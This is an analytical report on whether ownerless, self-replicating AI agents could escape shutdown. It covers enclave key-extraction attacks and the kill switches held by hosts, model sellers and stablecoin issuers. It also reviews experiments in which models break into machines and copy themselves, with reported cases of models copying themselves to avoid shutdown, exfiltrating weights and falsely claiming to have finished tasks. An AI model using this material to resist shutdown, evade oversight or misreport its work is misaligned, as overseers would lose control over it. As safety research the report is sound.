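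Requiring payment in BUNKER fits his explanation. A stablecoin would suit an agent's rent better, but BUNKER holders gain if every customer has to buy the token first. Honest compute markets also have their own tokens, so this isn't proof. But BUNKER was trading within days, while nobody seems to have documented an agent renting a server through MoltBunker. On this evidence, MoltBunker was mainly a way to sell a token, though it isn't publicly known who profited or how much.

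Edwards thinks the idea matters even if the project was a fraud. Encrypted containers, anonymous networks and crypto payments all work, so somebody could build such a service if someone paid for it. "No kill switch" would mean that the operator could not stop every copy at once. Each host could still delete the containers on its own machine, and would have a reason to if the tenants caused trouble.

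### Copying the text but not the model

Neither project copies a model. MoltBunker's "clones" would have consisted of skill files, which are written instructions for the agent. An automaton's child starts with the same program and constitution as its parent, some money, and a genesis prompt that the parent wrote. The child has its own wallet and identity, and the README doesn't mention any transfer of the parent's memories or private key, so the child is more like a subsidiary than a copy. If the parent's machine fails and the only copy of its key is lost, the parent's savings are lost too, even if it has children.

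In 2026, people who discuss AI risk began using the term "personality self-replicators" for agents that spread by copying the text that gives them their character and aims, while the model stays on a company's servers. Most threat models had focused on an AI that copies its own weights. Copying a personality doesn't require stealing anything from an AI company, and it takes much less hardware. The personality fits in a few small files, and a \$5 server can run the loop that sends requests to the model, whereas a terabyte of weights needs several expensive chips.

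Such an agent can also keep running after losing its model. If one company bans it, the same files will work with another company's model, though perhaps less well, because its abilities depend on the model. It would become more capable whenever a supplier released a better model. Claude Fable's score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9 to 41.3 percent in a single generation.

An AI company that supplies an agent's model can read everything the agent sends. If the company finds one copy of the agent, it can search its other customers' requests for text that the other copies probably share. Edwards lists further signs, such as requests that recur on a timer and frequent use of a wallet. An agent that runs an open-weight model on chips it rents sends no such requests to anyone. In February 2026, Edwards expected that hobbyists might be able to run a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 at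 home within a year or two. If he is right, an agent will be able to carry its own model with it without paying high rent for chips.

A personality may not need its own server. Edwards describes how a "prompt worm" could spread if an agent reads a post containing instructions, follows them and posts the same instructions for other agents to read. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated the principle with AI email assistants in 2024. The owners of the infected agents would pay for the model calls, so the worm wouldn't have to earn money, but they could switch off their agents once they noticed the bill.

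Once the copies are out of control, it makes little difference whether a person wrote the first prompt or an agent drifted into copying itself, though a person doing it on purpose seems much more likely. In either case, copying the files is easy, but finding somewhere to put them is hard because a new server normally requires an account. Conway Cloud removes this step, and would do so for any agent with a wallet.

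### The five questions

Automaton is an agent, but MoltBunker is only a hosting service, so MoltBunker's column describes what it would have provided to a customer if its advertising were true.

| | Automaton | MoltBunker, as advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Conway or the model's developer can cut it off | Supplies none |
| Compute | Rents servers without a human account, chiefly from Conway | Servers in many places |
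| Money | No published case of an agent covering its costs | A new expense, in a volatile token |
| Persistence | Can start children, which share its dependence on Conway | Copies with separate hosts |
| Adaptation | Can rewrite its code and change models | None |

In theory, Automaton does better than TEE_HEE or Spore.fun, particularly on compute and adaptation. Its weak point is that every automaton in the standard design depends on Conway. If Wen ran out of money or shut Conway down, an automaton would have to find another seller that accepts its payments, rewrite its Conway-specific code, and move its files and key to a new machine before the old one was shut off. The design permits all of this, but nobody has reported an automaton doing it.

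## What can still switch such an agent off

Moving an automaton into an enclave would not free it from Conway, because whoever runs the machine could still switch it off.

Allen and colleagues distinguish three properties that a trusted computer can have. Confidentiality means outsiders can't read what it is doing, integrity means they can't tamper with it, and availability means it keeps working, even when somebody wants it to stop. Enclaves provide confidentiality and integrity. Public blockchains provide integrity and availability, but anyone can read what they record. Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, though some other chains have had several.

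The blockchain keeps only an ownerless agent's wallet available, so the agent needs other hosts to keep running if its current one shuts down. Using both technologies therefore does not give it all three properties.

### Every extra host can leak the key

Suppose each host has a 20 percent chance each week of switching off its copy of the agent, and a 2 percent chance of being able and willing to extract the agent's key. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the hosts as independent.

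| Hosts that hold the key | Chance that all switch off in the same week | Chance that at least one takes the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 20 | practically zero | 33% |
| 50 | practically zero | 64% |

An agent with copies on five hosts is very unlikely to lose them all at once, but spreading to fifty will more likely than not give a thief access to its wallet.

The same conflict appears in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. Having more operators run the same program makes tampering harder, because one honest operator can notice that another's results differ. But each operator who holds a secret is another who could reveal it.

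The agent could split its wallet key among the hosts so that none holds all of it. If any *k* of *n* hosts can together sign a payment, *k* dishonest hosts can steal the money. But if *n* − *k* + 1 hosts switch off, too few remain to sign and the money is stuck. With five hosts and *k* = 3, either stealing or freezing the money takes three hosts. Raising *k* to 5 means that all five must conspire to steal, but any single host can then freeze the wallet. Whatever value of *k* the developer picks, somebody who controls three of the five hosts can do one or the other. Splitting the key also slows the agent down, because the hosts have to exchange messages for every signature.

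### Opening an enclave for under \$1,000

The 2 percent in the table depends on how hard it is to get a key out of an enclave. In autumn 2025, two academic teams published three attacks that made this look much easier than the industry had assumed.

A server's main memory sits in modules outside the processor, so the processor encrypts the enclave's data before writing it there. Early enclaves for personal computers also checked that nobody had altered the memory, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel gave up some of these defences in its server chips. It also chose a form of encryption that gives the same result whenever the same data is written to the same place. Somebody watching the memory can't read the data directly, but can spot repetitions and work out secrets from them.

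All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | under \$50 | DDR4 | Redirects protected memory, so the attacker can corrupt it or restore old contents |
| WireTap | about \$1,000 | DDR4 | Extracts an Intel machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | under \$1,000 | DDR5 (newer) | Extracts attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from AMD ones |

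Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the board behaves normally at first and turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch". According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this work, Battering RAM defeats the firmware defences that manufacturers added after an earlier attack.

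WireTap and TEE.fail came from a team centred on Georgia Tech and Purdue University. WireTap took under 45 minutes, and most of its cost went on the recording equipment. It exposed several blockchain projects, including Phala and Secret Network (The Hacker News, 2025). TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, which a host already has (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). It takes three minutes according to Schneier's post and about fifteen according to the Ritual engineer.

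In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around \$170,000, and that they built theirs from second-hand parts. With an extracted attestation key, they could sign a statement that any program was running in a genuine enclave when it was actually running unprotected. They did this with Dstack, the software that TEE_HEE ran on, and also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a statement from a different computer. So even a customer who carefully checks an agent's attestation could be dealing with an ordinary program whose owner can read everything.

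### The repair puts the agent in a known building

The chip makers did not treat this as a fault. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside what its enclaves protect against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Intel has told the researchers that a software update cannot change the memory encryption of existing chips, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

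The companies have a point, because they designed these chips for guarded data centres. According to Wombatech (2025), they market the chips as offering protection even when an intruder has taken over a server's operating system, which doesn't imply protection from someone who can open the case. But crypto projects had been letting anyone with an enclave join their networks, wherever the machine was. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, argues that ignoring physical attacks made sense when they required million-dollar equipment, but no longer does now that graduate students can afford to build an interposer.

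Phala abandoned SGX, the older type of Intel enclave, across its network in response to WireTap. Phala (2025) said its master key was safe because only approved "gatekeepers" held it. Others tried to establish where a machine is and who looks after it. In a scheme called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider holds a particular chip. Intel has proposed that operators sign a statement for each chip they control, but the Ritual engineer reported in 2026 that Intel hadn't yet released the tools.

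These measures replace trust in the chip with trust in whoever owns the building, without repairing the encryption. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already vetted its operators or began to, and none said it would stay open to anybody with a valid attestation. Some networks are partial exceptions, such as Secret Network, which lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without individual approval. When a reader of the post asked whether the advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the author replied that their custody of the machines is what closes the gap today.

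An agent running on a stranger's machine risks losing its key to the host. Its key is safer in a vetted data centre, but there a named company with a legal department can be ordered to shut the agent down. That tradeoff is reasonable for a bank but bad for an agent that nobody is supposed to be able to stop.

### What the authorities could do with the machine

Police who find the server can switch it off, and with the right equipment they could also extract the agent's private key and take its money.

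One machine might be enough to reach the other copies as well. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network, which then sent them the secret its members share. The TEE.fail researchers took a Secret node's private key straight from its enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. If a family of agents passes its shared wallet key to any machine with a valid attestation, investigators could get the key in the same way by posing as a new replica. Nobody appears to have tried this against a family of agents.

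Officers could spoil this plan by cutting the machine's power during a raid. The interposer has to be in place while the enclave is using the key, and if the only copy of the key was in that machine's memory, nobody can access the money once the power is cut. Investigators would do better with a cooperative host, who could prepare the machine before the agent starts running on it. On a market where anyone can be a host, investigators could also offer machines themselves.

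A cloud company may be able to break into an enclave without opening the machine. The Ritual engineer describes BadAML, an attack that uses the configuration code a host supplies when a virtual machine starts. The virtual machine's operating system runs this code with access to all of its memory, including the encrypted part. The security company Edgeless Systems made the attack work on AMD hardware. The engineer also notes that US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. The engineer speculates that such a letter could force Intel or AMD to hand over signing keys, and argues that these keys, combined with a cloud company's control over the machine, would completely defeat the enclave.

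Allen and colleagues agree that nothing in the design would stop a spy agency and a manufacturer from producing valid attestations for a fake enclave, but note that this doesn't necessarily let them decrypt a real enclave that is already running. The agency and manufacturer could still join the agent's network in disguise, which may be all they need.

Thieves can use the same physical methods, and they have more reason to act quickly. An agent that builds up a lot of money while running on cheap, unvetted machines may well lose it to a dishonest host before any investigator has heard of the agent.

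### Who rents out enclaves with AI chips

To keep both its key and its model private, an agent needs a machine with an enclave and a confidential AI chip, and a seller who accepts crypto without checking the customer's identity. Akash and io.net rent out AI chips for crypto, but an ordinary rented machine has no enclave. The large clouds offer enclaves but know who their customers are.

The best measure of supply would be a count of machines that meet both conditions, but few providers are known. Allen and colleagues list NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes as companies that already sell answers from models running inside enclaves, and they mention a preview from Microsoft. Venice accepts crypto without requiring an account. For renting a whole machine, the Ritual engineer recommends Phala Cloud, which has AI chips, but warns of dependence on a single vendor and of a capacity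 limit that gets tighter as more agents arrive. Phala runs on the machines of mid-sized hosting companies.

Supply is even more concentrated among chipmakers. Nvidia makes the chips for the confidential AI platform that Allen and colleagues consider the most mature, and each chip works alongside an Intel or AMD processor that has its own enclave. However many sellers there are, most of this market therefore depends on three companies.

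The size of the model further limits where an agent can run. Machines on a decentralized market usually communicate over the public internet, which is slow, so an agent can't easily spread one large model over chips in several cities. The 16 chips that run DeepSeek-R1 must be close together, and one operator can switch off all of them. An agent with a small model can run in far more places but will probably earn less.

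Darkbloom, an Eigen Labs project that runs AI models on people's Macs, could add many possible hosts. But it relies on Apple's operating system for protection instead of encrypted memory, and a central coordinator run by Eigen Labs assigns the work. A rogue AI that accepts its host reading its memory has even more hosts to choose from, and one that steals computers doesn't need a seller.

### Cutting off answers, money and customers

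The company that supplies an agent's model can act faster than anyone except the host. It only has to block an account or a wallet address, and every copy of the agent that buys from the company loses its model within minutes, unless the software can switch to another seller.

Confidential model services weaken one of the defences described earlier, in which a company that has found one copy of the agent searches other customers' requests for the same text. If the model runs in an enclave, the seller can't read any requests, whether they come from a patient asking medical questions or a rogue agent. The seller can still refuse a known wallet, but a new wallet costs nothing, so the seller would have to recognise the agent by its payments or the timing of its requests.

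A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address with a single transaction, and the agent then loses the use of any stablecoins it keeps there. If an agent spends \$24 a day and keeps a week's expenses in stablecoins, a freeze costs it \$168. Any savings it holds in ether are safe. But it also has to give every customer a new address, which the issuer can freeze too. The agent can demand ether instead, but ether's price is volatile and the agent would lose customers who only have dollars. Freezing the money of a host or model seller that knowingly serves the agent might work better, because such a business has more to lose and can't change its address every week.

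Domain registrars and social-media platforms can cut an agent off from its audience within hours. This would end the income of an agent like Spore.fun's, which depended on attention for its money. An agent that sold translations to regular customers could carry on by email. Either agent would keep running as long as it had savings.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* mentions delisted websites, frozen stablecoins and data services that refuse to deal with the agent, and calls these measures "quarantine rather than culling". The phrase fits them, though a host can still shut down a running copy.

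The blockchain itself is hard to use as an off switch, though people have done it once. In 2016, after a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, most of the Ethereum community agreed to change the chain's record to undo the theft. The rest refused, and the chain split in two. A community is very unlikely to do this over something as minor as an agent that writes product descriptions.

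### Four conditions for one small agent

Developers can also keep a key that lets them change the agent's code, so they can repair it, restrict it or tell it to stop. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) gave up that power over the on-chain part of an experimental agent and carefully listed what could still halt the agent.

The agent's neural network has only 416 weights, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, and the software computes them all from the agent's private key. The Solana blockchain rejects any step unless the agent proves that it is still using those weights. Suzuki wanted to give an agent an identity that nobody can swap for another, not to make it survive. On 2 August 2026, Suzuki permanently removed the authority to change the programs on the chain, which run on Solana's test network, where the currency is worthless.

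The agent continues only if four conditions hold:

1. Solana keeps producing blocks.
2. The agent's account holds more than a minimum balance.
3. Somebody runs the computer that produces the proofs, and pays the transaction fees.
4. A designated data source signs the agent's input at every step.

In the experiments, the operator controlled the proofs and the data source and had funded the account. Destroying the update key prevented anyone from rewriting the rules, but the operator could still stop the agent at any time by doing nothing. Even with a friendly operator, the longest timed run lasted 2.36 days, and its host had to resume it twice.

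The agent's balance limited how many steps it could take. In one run of 168 steps, the program took 10,000 units of currency at each step, and the balance fell from 12,000,000 to 10,320,000. The minimum was 10,000,000, so the agent could have taken 32 more steps. Suzuki confirmed with a separate agent that the chain rejects a step when the balance is too low.

Suzuki's paper also describes how future versions might remove the operator's control. An agent that earns and spends its own money would no longer need a sponsor. If the key were moved into an enclave or split among several machines, the operator would lose control of the proofs. A committee could replace the single data source, and the agent could derive new keys for its children. Each extension has a sensible purpose, but together they would produce a self-funding, self-replicating agent that no single operator could halt. Suzuki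 therefore holds that no one should give the agent the ability to earn and reproduce until a committee can pause it.

The warning matters because it comes from somebody building the parts, and because different developers could add them one at a time without anyone deciding to build an unstoppable agent. But Suzuki overstates the protection the enclave offers. It would stop the operator from copying the key, but not from switching off the computer that makes the proofs. The paper acknowledges this in its limitations section, and says that strong resistance to interference would need both a distributed key and several machines able to produce proofs.

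### Bankrupt, and then revived by whom?

A gift of money meets only one of Suzuki's four conditions, the minimum balance. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* claims that such a gift can revive a bankrupt agent even after decades, but the gift would not replace a missing computer, restart a data source that has stopped signing or bring back a chain that has shut down.

For Suzuki's agent to take another step, somebody would need the private key as well as money, because every step requires the agent's signature. If the operator has deleted the key, no amount of money sent to the account would let the agent continue.

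Long gaps make revival harder. Suppose an agent had gone bankrupt in early 2025, and its key was in a store that would release the key only to an SGX enclave on Phala. By that October, Phala was shutting down SGX, so a donor in 2035 could still send the agent money on the blockchain, but Phala would have no machine that could receive the key. Intel also eventually stops updating old chips, and a key store with strict security rules rejects machines that aren't up to date. A bankrupt agent can't move before this happens, as a running one could.

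The possibility that a bankrupt agent will be revived is more worrying over weeks than over decades. A host may keep an unpaid customer's files for a while, and an admirer, an investor or a criminal could pay the bill in that time. Suzuki notes that nothing stops a third party from topping up a malicious agent's account. Defenders therefore can't rely on bankruptcy to permanently stop an agent that others are willing to fund, unless they also remove its files.

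### Fast switches and wide ones

Each of the agent's dependencies gives somebody a way to stop or weaken it:

| What the agent needs | Who can withdraw it | How fast | Documented use | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The machine's operator or data centre | Seconds, once they find the machine | Routine with ordinary customers | Copies on other hosts |
| Compute market | Each host; whoever runs the website or coordinator | Minutes to days | Enclave networks began vetting hosts in 2025 | Another market or an ordinary cloud |
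| Valid attestation | The chip maker; whoever checks it | At the next check | Phala dropped SGX in 2025 | Another maker's chip, or no enclave |
| Model | The company selling the answers | Minutes | Routine with abusive accounts | Another seller or an open-weight model |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | One transaction | Freezes under sanctions | Ether or bitcoin |
| Domain and social accounts | Registrar or platform | Hours | Routine with spam bots | New accounts, usually with fewer followers |
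| Code | Whoever holds the update key | One update | Spore.fun's developers changed how agents launched | None is needed if the code still works |
| Its own money | Customers who stop paying | Days to months | The chain halted Suzuki's test agent | A gift from anyone |

Most documented uses were against people or ordinary software, so they show that the power exists but not how well it would work against an agent trying to evade it.

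The host acts fastest but can stop only the copies on its own machines. The chip maker can affect every copy that uses its enclaves, but slowly. The company that sells the model can act quickly and reach many copies, so it is the best place to start if all the agents use the same company. If they run an open-weight model on rented chips, no model seller can cut them off, and enclave attestation is one of the few things that all the copies may still share.

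### When every copy trusts the same chip maker

Intel can withdraw its certificate for a chip, so that anyone who checks an attestation from that chip will reject it. The processor will still run the program, and the agent can still sign payments with the key it has. The withdrawal affects the agent when it next has to provide an attestation, for example to a key store that must pass the agent's key to a new machine, or to a customer who requires one.

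If all copies depend on such a store, rejecting a whole type of chip prevents new copies from starting. At the takedown rate of 0.08 a day used in the earlier example, ten existing copies would then all be gone after about five weeks on average. Defenders wouldn't have to work any faster, because the population could no longer replace its losses. The company or committee that runs the key store could also do this without Intel, by refusing to release the key.

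A single certificate is a much narrower target. Every chip has its own attestation key, and according to the Ritual engineer, Intel's standard attestation also contains an identifier for the individual processor. An agent that publishes its attestation reveals which chip it runs on, and a cooperative host or manufacturer may be able to trace the agent. If the agent keeps its attestation private, it loses the public proof that made people trust it with their money.

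Revoking one chip is less useful when somebody has stolen its key. As Keysight explains, a verifier can't tell whether a signature came from a genuine enclave or from a thief with the key. Until someone discovers the theft, the thief can use that one key to make any number of unprotected machines look genuine. An agent could also use stolen keys to pass off ordinary machines as enclaves, though it would be deceiving its customers about the protection they were paying for.

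Rejecting a whole type of chip would hurt many lawful users. Nearly half of Ethereum's blocks now come from systems that use trusted computing, according to Allen and colleagues, and cloud companies sell enclaves to protect banking and health data. Phala could abandon SGX in 2025 because it had newer enclaves to move to and its master key was elsewhere. If Intel rejected its current chips to stop a few agents, its customers would have to move to AMD or do without attestation, and some would lose access to data that only an attested enclave can unlock. Governments would probably accept this harm only to stop an agent that was already doing serious damage.

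Revocation might still fail. If its developer had prepared it to run on several makers' chips, an agent could move to AMD's, and a rogue AI that had never used an enclave would be unaffected. Revocation is most effective against agents that rely on proving to depositors and customers that they are sealed. To stop a rogue AI, somebody would still have to find the machines it runs on.

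## Experiments on whether models can copy themselves

The number of machines defenders would have to find depends on how easily a model can copy itself onto new ones. Researchers have tested this since 2024 and have reported success rates from zero to 90 percent, but they set very different tasks. In some tests the model already had access to the second machine, while in others it had to break in first. In the two 2026 tests with the most capable models, those models installed a smaller model rather than copies of themselves.

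### Copying to a machine that is already open

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, reported that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves without human help. Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* gives success rates of 50 to 90 percent. The result looked alarming because OpenAI and Google had rated their own models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

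The team's larger study of March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 models ten times each. The agent received a command line, access to a second machine and an instruction to copy itself, but no steps to follow. The second machine was a container on a server the researchers controlled. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and its agent software ran there and answered requests independently of the original. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from one attempt in ten for a model with 14 billion parameters to seven in ten for one with 123 billion.

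One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the exact ranking of the models means little. The finding that more capable models did better is more reliable.

The researchers used open-weight models, so the replicas could run without a company's servers. But the task left out most of what would make a rogue AI hard to get rid of. The agent didn't have to find a machine, pay for it, break into it or keep access to it. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades without AI, and an ordinary script could have copied these files.

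A model adds the ability to deal with surprises. In further tests, the Fudan team removed some of the software the agent needed, restricted the network or left too little disk space, and in some cases the agent worked around the problem. The team also reports cases in which an agent doing an unrelated task noticed that humans planned to shut it down, and copied itself first. These examples show that such behaviour is possible, but provide little evidence of how often it would happen.

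### Twenty kinds of task, and the identity check

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, broke the problem into pieces. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four domains:

| Domain | Example of a task | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a protected server | Succeeded against simple security, struggled with more realistic defences |
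| Replicating onto compute | Set up copies across a network, each able to repeat the task | Struggled |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check with a fabricated document | Good at renting machines and at crypto payments, failed the identity check completely |
| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled to build anything robust |

The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, report that it scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of 20 when they used only the hardest versions. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a probability *p* of success on each independent attempt reaches 50 percent when

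$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.5$$

which gives a *p* of only 6.7 percent. That may be good enough for setting up a server, since nobody minds nine failed installations. It would be nearly useless against a bank that locks out a customer after three bad documents.

The institute simulated outside services where it could. It cautioned that a model that can't do the individual tasks probably can't copy itself, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. The scores may also be too low, because some models claimed to have finished without doing anything and others refused after noticing that they were in a simulation.

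The failed identity check is the most relevant result for ownerless agents. The models of early 2025 could already navigate a cloud company's website, choose a suitable machine and send cryptocurrency, but they couldn't convince anybody that they were a person. The institute expected better image generators to improve their chances substantially. Agents wouldn't need that improvement to buy from a seller who never asks for identification.

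In its trends report of December 2025, the institute put success on replication-related tasks at 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. These are still separate tasks, so success on them doesn't show that a model can carry out the whole process. Meanwhile, Anthropic has removed replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer holds up releases because of it.

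### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published the first test in which a model had to break into a second machine before copying anything to it. The researchers told the agent to get into a named machine and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

The researchers still made the task easier in several ways. The agent knew the target's address. The target had a single, easy flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. It also had an AI chip big enough to run the model, and it kept its login details where real websites rarely keep them. However, no human took part after the first instruction.

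These are the results for the Claude and Qwen models, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

| Model doing the work | Gained full control of the target | Left a working replica | Share of successful break-ins that led to a replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 83% |
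| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 30% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 9 of 25 | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 16% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 57% |

Counting the four runs in which Opus 4.6 refused lowers its success rate from 81 to 73 percent. Opus installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying itself, because it had no access to its own weights, which Anthropic keeps. A rogue Opus that escaped this way would have left behind a weaker successor with a different character. Three of the four Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the best did so in a third of the runs on a single chip.

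The table also shows that Opus 4 broke into the target every time in 2025 but hardly ever left a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was far better at moving a model and starting it. The progress came from that skill, because the target was too easy to leave room for improvement at breaking in. The skill is just as useful on a rented machine, which an agent doesn't have to break into.

Palisade then tested whether the replicas could repeat the process. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent at the first machine to 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand times, but copies could try again, and some chains worked. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours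 and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers had rented all four machines, made three of them vulnerable and arranged for each copy to find the next. They don't give a success rate for this demonstration.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure that Palisade cites. If every copy produced another each hour, one would become more than 130,000 in 17 hours, but the copies would run out of machines to take before then. Palisade thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable chip.

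Watkins, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, objected that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would attract attention, and said that something as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself this way. He is right about Mythos, but the objection is weaker for smaller models. The larger Qwen takes up about 119 gigabytes, and companies that own AI chips routinely move files of that size. Most networks where such a transfer would look odd have no machine that could run the model.

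### Able and willing

Every success in Palisade's test began with an instruction to copy a model. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025.

Researchers have provoked models into trying to copy themselves. Palisade cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. In another study, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers gave them control of a cluster of machines and pressured them to keep a service running.

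If a person releases the agent on purpose, none of this matters much, and the main protection would be the models' refusals, which were erratic. The larger Qwen refused in 62 percent of runs at the first machine, none at the second and 78 percent at the third. Describing the task as a contest or a safety test sometimes changed its answer. Anyone who has the weights can also train the refusals away.

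### Fifteen TV boxes

The shortage of suitable machines would matter less if a model could run on cheap household devices. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They conclude that small models may be months away from spreading across smart ovens, TV boxes and similar devices, but this conclusion combines several experiments, and no single model did everything.

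One experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobby computers to data-centre machines, but most of these had far more computing power than an oven. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when the model could pass notes from one generation to the next. This is a modest form of adaptation, because the notes help later copies avoid their predecessors' mistakes while the weights stay the same.

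Another experiment ran a model on cheap hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes costing about \$55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or about one word every three or four seconds. At that speed, setting up another copy would take 71 to 150 hours.

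The spreading took place on eight virtual devices, which the researchers simulated on rented servers and deliberately left open. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that they had also removed some security steps. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed a much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

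So the only model that could spread was too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Their forecast extends past improvement in a general index of AI ability and assumes that a small model with the same index score would be as good at this task. Palisade's data provide some support for this, since a 35-billion-parameter Qwen went from no working replicas to 13 percent in one version. But even if a model of that size matched GLM-5.2, it would still need 15 boxes, and the boxes would be no faster.

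The boxes would also be unreliable. If each is switched on and connected 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all fifteen are available together only 46 percent of the time:

$$0.95^{15} \approx 0.46$$

A replicator could keep spare boxes for each part of the model, at the price of needing more of them.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years of work. The copies would work at the same time, though, so the threat is less far-fetched than that figure makes it seem. Two million devices could hold 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, and growing from one copy to that number takes 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours each, that is seven to fifteen weeks, if nothing fails and the copies always find another open device. This is slow for malware, since an ordinary worm can reach tens of thousands of machines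 in minutes.

### How much of "out of reach" is out of date

Allen and colleagues judged in June 2026, based on RepliBench's results from the previous year, that AI agents could not yet copy themselves onto outside infrastructure. Palisade had published its experiment a month before their assessment.

The judgement no longer holds for the copying itself. A model from early 2026 usually manages to install another model on a machine it can get into, and a small open-weight model sometimes manages to install itself. Palisade found this, and so did a team in Toronto, which built a worm around a freely available model and released it in an isolated virtual environment, as Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports. Zhou and Freeman describe it as searching its network, breaking into other machines and copying the weights to them. The worm could work out a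 different attack for each machine, whereas earlier worms could only follow their makers' instructions, so fixing the flaw they used would stop them all.

The 2026 tests hardly touched the three weaknesses that the AI Security Institute had named: identity checks, robust and lasting installations, and realistic defences around the weights. The models did not have to convince anyone that they were human, and the ones that copied their own weights could do so freely. Palisade's test counted a run as a success as soon as the replica answered, even if the replica would have crashed an hour later. Nobody was looking for the replicas or trying to shut them down, so researchers have measured how well models make new copies in favourable conditions but not how often those copies would be taken down.

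A team could measure how long the average copy lasts by letting a model spread over a closed network and paying another team to remove it. The institute named end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as a direction for future research, and the work of 2026 has gone about halfway toward them.

### What it takes to steal good machines

A rogue AI can get more computers by paying for them or breaking into them. The targets in all these experiments were easy to break into. To spread through well-maintained computers, a worm needs what Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, call an elite exploit, which is an attack on widely used software that gives far-reaching control of the machine without anyone clicking on anything.

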